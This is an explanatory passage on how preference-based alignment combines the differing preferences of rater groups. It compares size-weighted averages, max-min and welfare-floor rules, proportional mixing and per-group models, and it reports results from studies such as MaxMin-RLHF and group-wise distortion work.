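The argument for weighting groups by size is that it counts every person equally. Shirali and colleagues argue that any other weights would need a strong justification. The economist John Harsanyi gave a more formal argument for weighted sums in 1955. He showed that if society's preferences over uncertain prospects follow the usual rules of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine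 the weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses Harsanyi's argument to support its own approach.

Weighting groups by size requires accurate estimates of their sizes. X's lead over Z is so small that Z would win if the large group had 58% of the raters and the medium group 27%. Clustering, or recruiting raters who don't match the model's users, could easily cause an error of two percentage points.

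Ordinary training on pooled choices follows the Borda count rather than this average. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the possible answers as responses and estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. The average weighted by group size put "not at all likely" first. They also prove that no method can recover the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

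Equal weight per group makes sense when each group deserves a say regardless of its size, as speakers of different languages might, or when group sizes in the data only reflect how raters were recruited. However, the result then depends on how finely the developer divides people, so people can gain influence by arguing that their group is really several groups. If the large group is split into three identical groups of 20% each, the averages over the five groups are 6.6 for X, 5 for Y and 6 for Z. The winner changes from Z to X, although nobody's preferences have changed.

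The max-min rule, which protects the worst-off group, reflects the idea that a few people should not suffer a large loss so that others can gain. The objection is that the rule ignores the size of the groups and of their gains. Choosing Y over X gives 60% of raters five points less each. A weighted average would choose Y only if the developer gave the small group, which has 15% of the raters, at least 43% of the weight.

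A welfare floor is a compromise between these rules. The developer picks the response with the highest average score, weighted by group size, but only from responses that every group scores at or above some minimum. With a minimum of 2, X drops out because the medium group scores it at 1, and Z wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when a model can mix its responses, a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to any group that would otherwise fall below it. In the example, raising the medium group's weight from 0.25 to 0.27 would be enough to select Z.

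### Separate reward models have no common scale

The example assumed that the groups' scores were comparable, but scores from separately trained reward models are not. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to all of the small group's scores changes none of its predicted choices. Its scores for X, Y and Z would then be 12, 15 and 12. The lowest scores across the groups would be 1 for X, 5 for Y and 6 for Z, so the max-min rule would choose Z instead of Y.

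Averages don't have this problem, because the extra points raise every response's average equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the preference data. This rules out the max-min rule and the rule that multiplies the groups' scores.

A developer can still protect groups by measuring each one's scores from a common starting point. For example, the rule could measure each group's loss relative to its favourite response, then select the response whose largest loss to any group is smallest. In the example, the largest loss is 9 points for X, 5 for Y and 4 for Z, so the rule selects Z. Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change the result. But this rule protects the group that loses most, which may not be the group that is worst off.

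Differences in scale are harder to correct. As with attributes, the gap between two scores reflects how predictably people choose, not how much they care. Suppose careful raters mildly prefer a response and choose it 90% of the time, while hurried raters care much more but choose it only 60% of the time. The careful raters' gap will be about five times as large. Shirali and colleagues' result does not cover this case, because they assume that the same formula links scores to choices in every group. If the medium group's scores were twice as large, the averages weighted by group size would be 6.8 for X and 8.9 for Z, and Z would win.

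Rescaling each group's scores to run from 0 to 1, as developers do with attributes, assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. In the example, the small group's range of 3 points would count as much as the medium group's range of 9. With equal weight per group, the averages would become 0.33 for X, 0.48 for Y and 0.40 for Z, so the winner would change from Z to Y.

### Training for the worst-off group

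MaxMin-RLHF, from 2024, was an early attempt to apply the max-min rule to language models. Chakraborty and colleagues first learn a reward model for each group. They then repeatedly find the group whose reward from the current language model is lowest and train the model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

The first test of MaxMin-RLHF used film reviews written by GPT-2, a small early language model. In the simulated feedback, 80% of raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because a short positive review satisfies both groups.

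A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The researchers trained single reward models on different mixtures of two groups' preferences. The reward model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices when the groups were the same size, but only 42.0% when the first group was ten times as large. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the original, averaged over three pairs of groups.

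| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The max-min rule explains only part of the large gap between the first and last rows for the second group. MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The gains over that row are 1.4 and 4.3 percentage points, on a test with only 50 prompts. *MPO* (2025) notes that the method also has practical drawbacks, since balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

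Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) later found little difference between the rules in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. Each country was one group with equal weight. They combined the countries' rewards by taking the average, minimum or maximum, or by using adaptive weights that favour countries the model has served badly so far. *APPA* (2026) also uses adaptive weights, on the grounds that a plain average can hide groups the model serves poorly.

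In one version of Srewa and colleagues' experiment, all four rules gave the same average error (0.05) and the same error for the worst-served country (0.06). In another, where the model ranked the answers, the worst-served country scored 0.47 out of 1 with the plain average and 0.44 with the minimum. A difference this small may be noise. They acknowledge that their survey data may be easy to align across groups. The choice of rule matters most when helping one group harms another, but here a single set of predictions may suit most countries fairly well.

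### Giving each group a share of the responses

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it could give each group's favourite response in proportion to the group's size. In the example with three groups, it would answer X 60% of the time, Z 25% and Y 15%. This prevents a 51% majority of raters from deciding every answer.

Xiao and colleagues propose group preference matching. They divide raters into groups so that each group's choices fit a Bradley–Terry model, convert each group's scores into probabilities for the responses, and average these probabilities with weights proportional to group size. They state that every valid way of dividing the raters gives the same result, which would solve the problem of where to draw group boundaries.

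Splitting the same raters into different groups can change the combined result. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. As a single group, they split evenly on every pair, so each response gets a probability of one third. If each rater is a separate group, each rater's favourite gets all of that group's probability, and the combined result is one half for A, none for B and one half for C. The proof fails here because it assumes that a group's probabilities are the average of its members' probabilities.

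In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid drawing boundaries between groups by defining a group as all raters with the same favourite response. Their method does not require knowing who belongs to which group. For each response, they take its lowest vote share in any comparison with another response. This is an upper limit on the share of raters who rank the response first, because those raters would vote for it in every comparison. The model then gives each response with a probability proportional to this limit.

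For the seven raters in the first example, A's worst pairwise result is 2 votes out of 7, B's is 3 and C's is 2. The method therefore gives A, B and C probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which match the shares of raters who rank them first. The probabilities do not always match these shares exactly. For the two raters with opposite rankings, each response gets 1/3, although neither rater ranks B first. No method that uses only pairwise votes can avoid such errors, because different sets of rankings can produce the same votes.

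Kim and colleagues also prove that a proportional rule cannot always choose the Condorcet winner, because that winner would have to get all of the probability, leaving nothing for people with a different favourite. They therefore add a setting that gradually shifts the rule from proportional shares towards the majority's choice, and test it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films.

| Method | Wins against a random film | Smallest share of its proportional probability that any group gets |
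|---|---|---|
| Proportional setting | 59.9% | 49% |
| Majority setting | 77.8% | 0% |
| Standard reward training | 77.8% | 0% |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 77.1% | 0% |

Making the result proportional here causes people to prefer it to a random film much less often. The differences were less clear when Kim and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with GPT-4.1 as the rater. For prompts where groups wanted different levels of expertise, the worst-represented group got 14% of its proportional share with the new method and 13% with a standard one. For prompts where groups wanted different styles, the figures were 50% and 38%.

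Random choice also limits manipulation. If a developer draws one rater at random and uses that rater's favourite answer, nobody can gain by lying about their own. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people have a strong preference and most others have a weak, opposite one. In the example with three groups, proportional shares give the groups average scores of 8.25, 3.85 and 2.45. The average weighted by group size is 6.28, which is lower than the average from always answering X or always answering Z. Proportional shares also suit questions of fact poorly, because a model should not repeat a false claim in 10% of its answers just because 10% of raters believe it.

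### A separate model for each group

Developers don't need a combining rule if each group can get its own response. If the large group gets X, the medium group Z and the small group Y, each has its favourite, and the average weighted by size rises to 9.25. A developer could train a model for each group or have one model adjust to the user. This works well for private answers where people differ only in taste.

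People usually belong to several groups. A user might be over 60, an expert and a parent, and the models for those groups might give different answers. Training a separate model for every combination of six characteristics could require 64 models, many with hardly any data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that handles overlapping groups with one comparison per rater. The method keeps a mix of responses for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups. After each comparison, it updates the mixes for that rater's groups.

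Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. They also used ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model produced while playing different people. For each group, they divided the value of its best single mix by the value the group received. A figure of 1.28 means the best mix would have been worth 28% more.

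| Method | Worst group, coffee | Worst group, answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Different mixes for different users | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One mix for everyone, from Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, a random choice served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did, because Nash learning suited the population as a whole at the expense of some groups. The gains from separate mixes may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers looked at part of the data before choosing the groups and deliberately included some whose preferences differed from the average. Their theory also shows that if group membership carries no information about preferences, separate mixes cannot improve on the worst-case guarantee for a single mix.

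*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that group methods rely on stable, coherent groups, while real preferences may shift. The developer also has to know which groups a user belongs to when the user asks a question, which may require personal information or a guess. Splitting the model also leaves disagreement inside a group unresolved. If the group of five in the first example had its own model, the three members who prefer B would still outvote the two who prefer A.

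Separate models do not help when one decision affects everyone. A hospital needs a single policy for allocating kidneys, and a website's moderation model either removes a post or leaves it up for all readers. The same problem arises when a private answer could endanger other people, whether groups have separate models or users choose their own weights. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a shared model may also be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

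Wojtowicz and colleagues studied such shared decisions using real choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses. For AI responses, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 people and calculated how each person would fare under different rules. Maximizing average welfare, ordinary training, and following a randomly drawn person each left some people worse off than random choices would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because of the effect of accommodating a small number of people's preferences.

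The developer who sets the weights and floors decides whose losses are acceptable. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary training on anonymous feedback already involves such a decision, because the choice of raters implicitly sets the weights.
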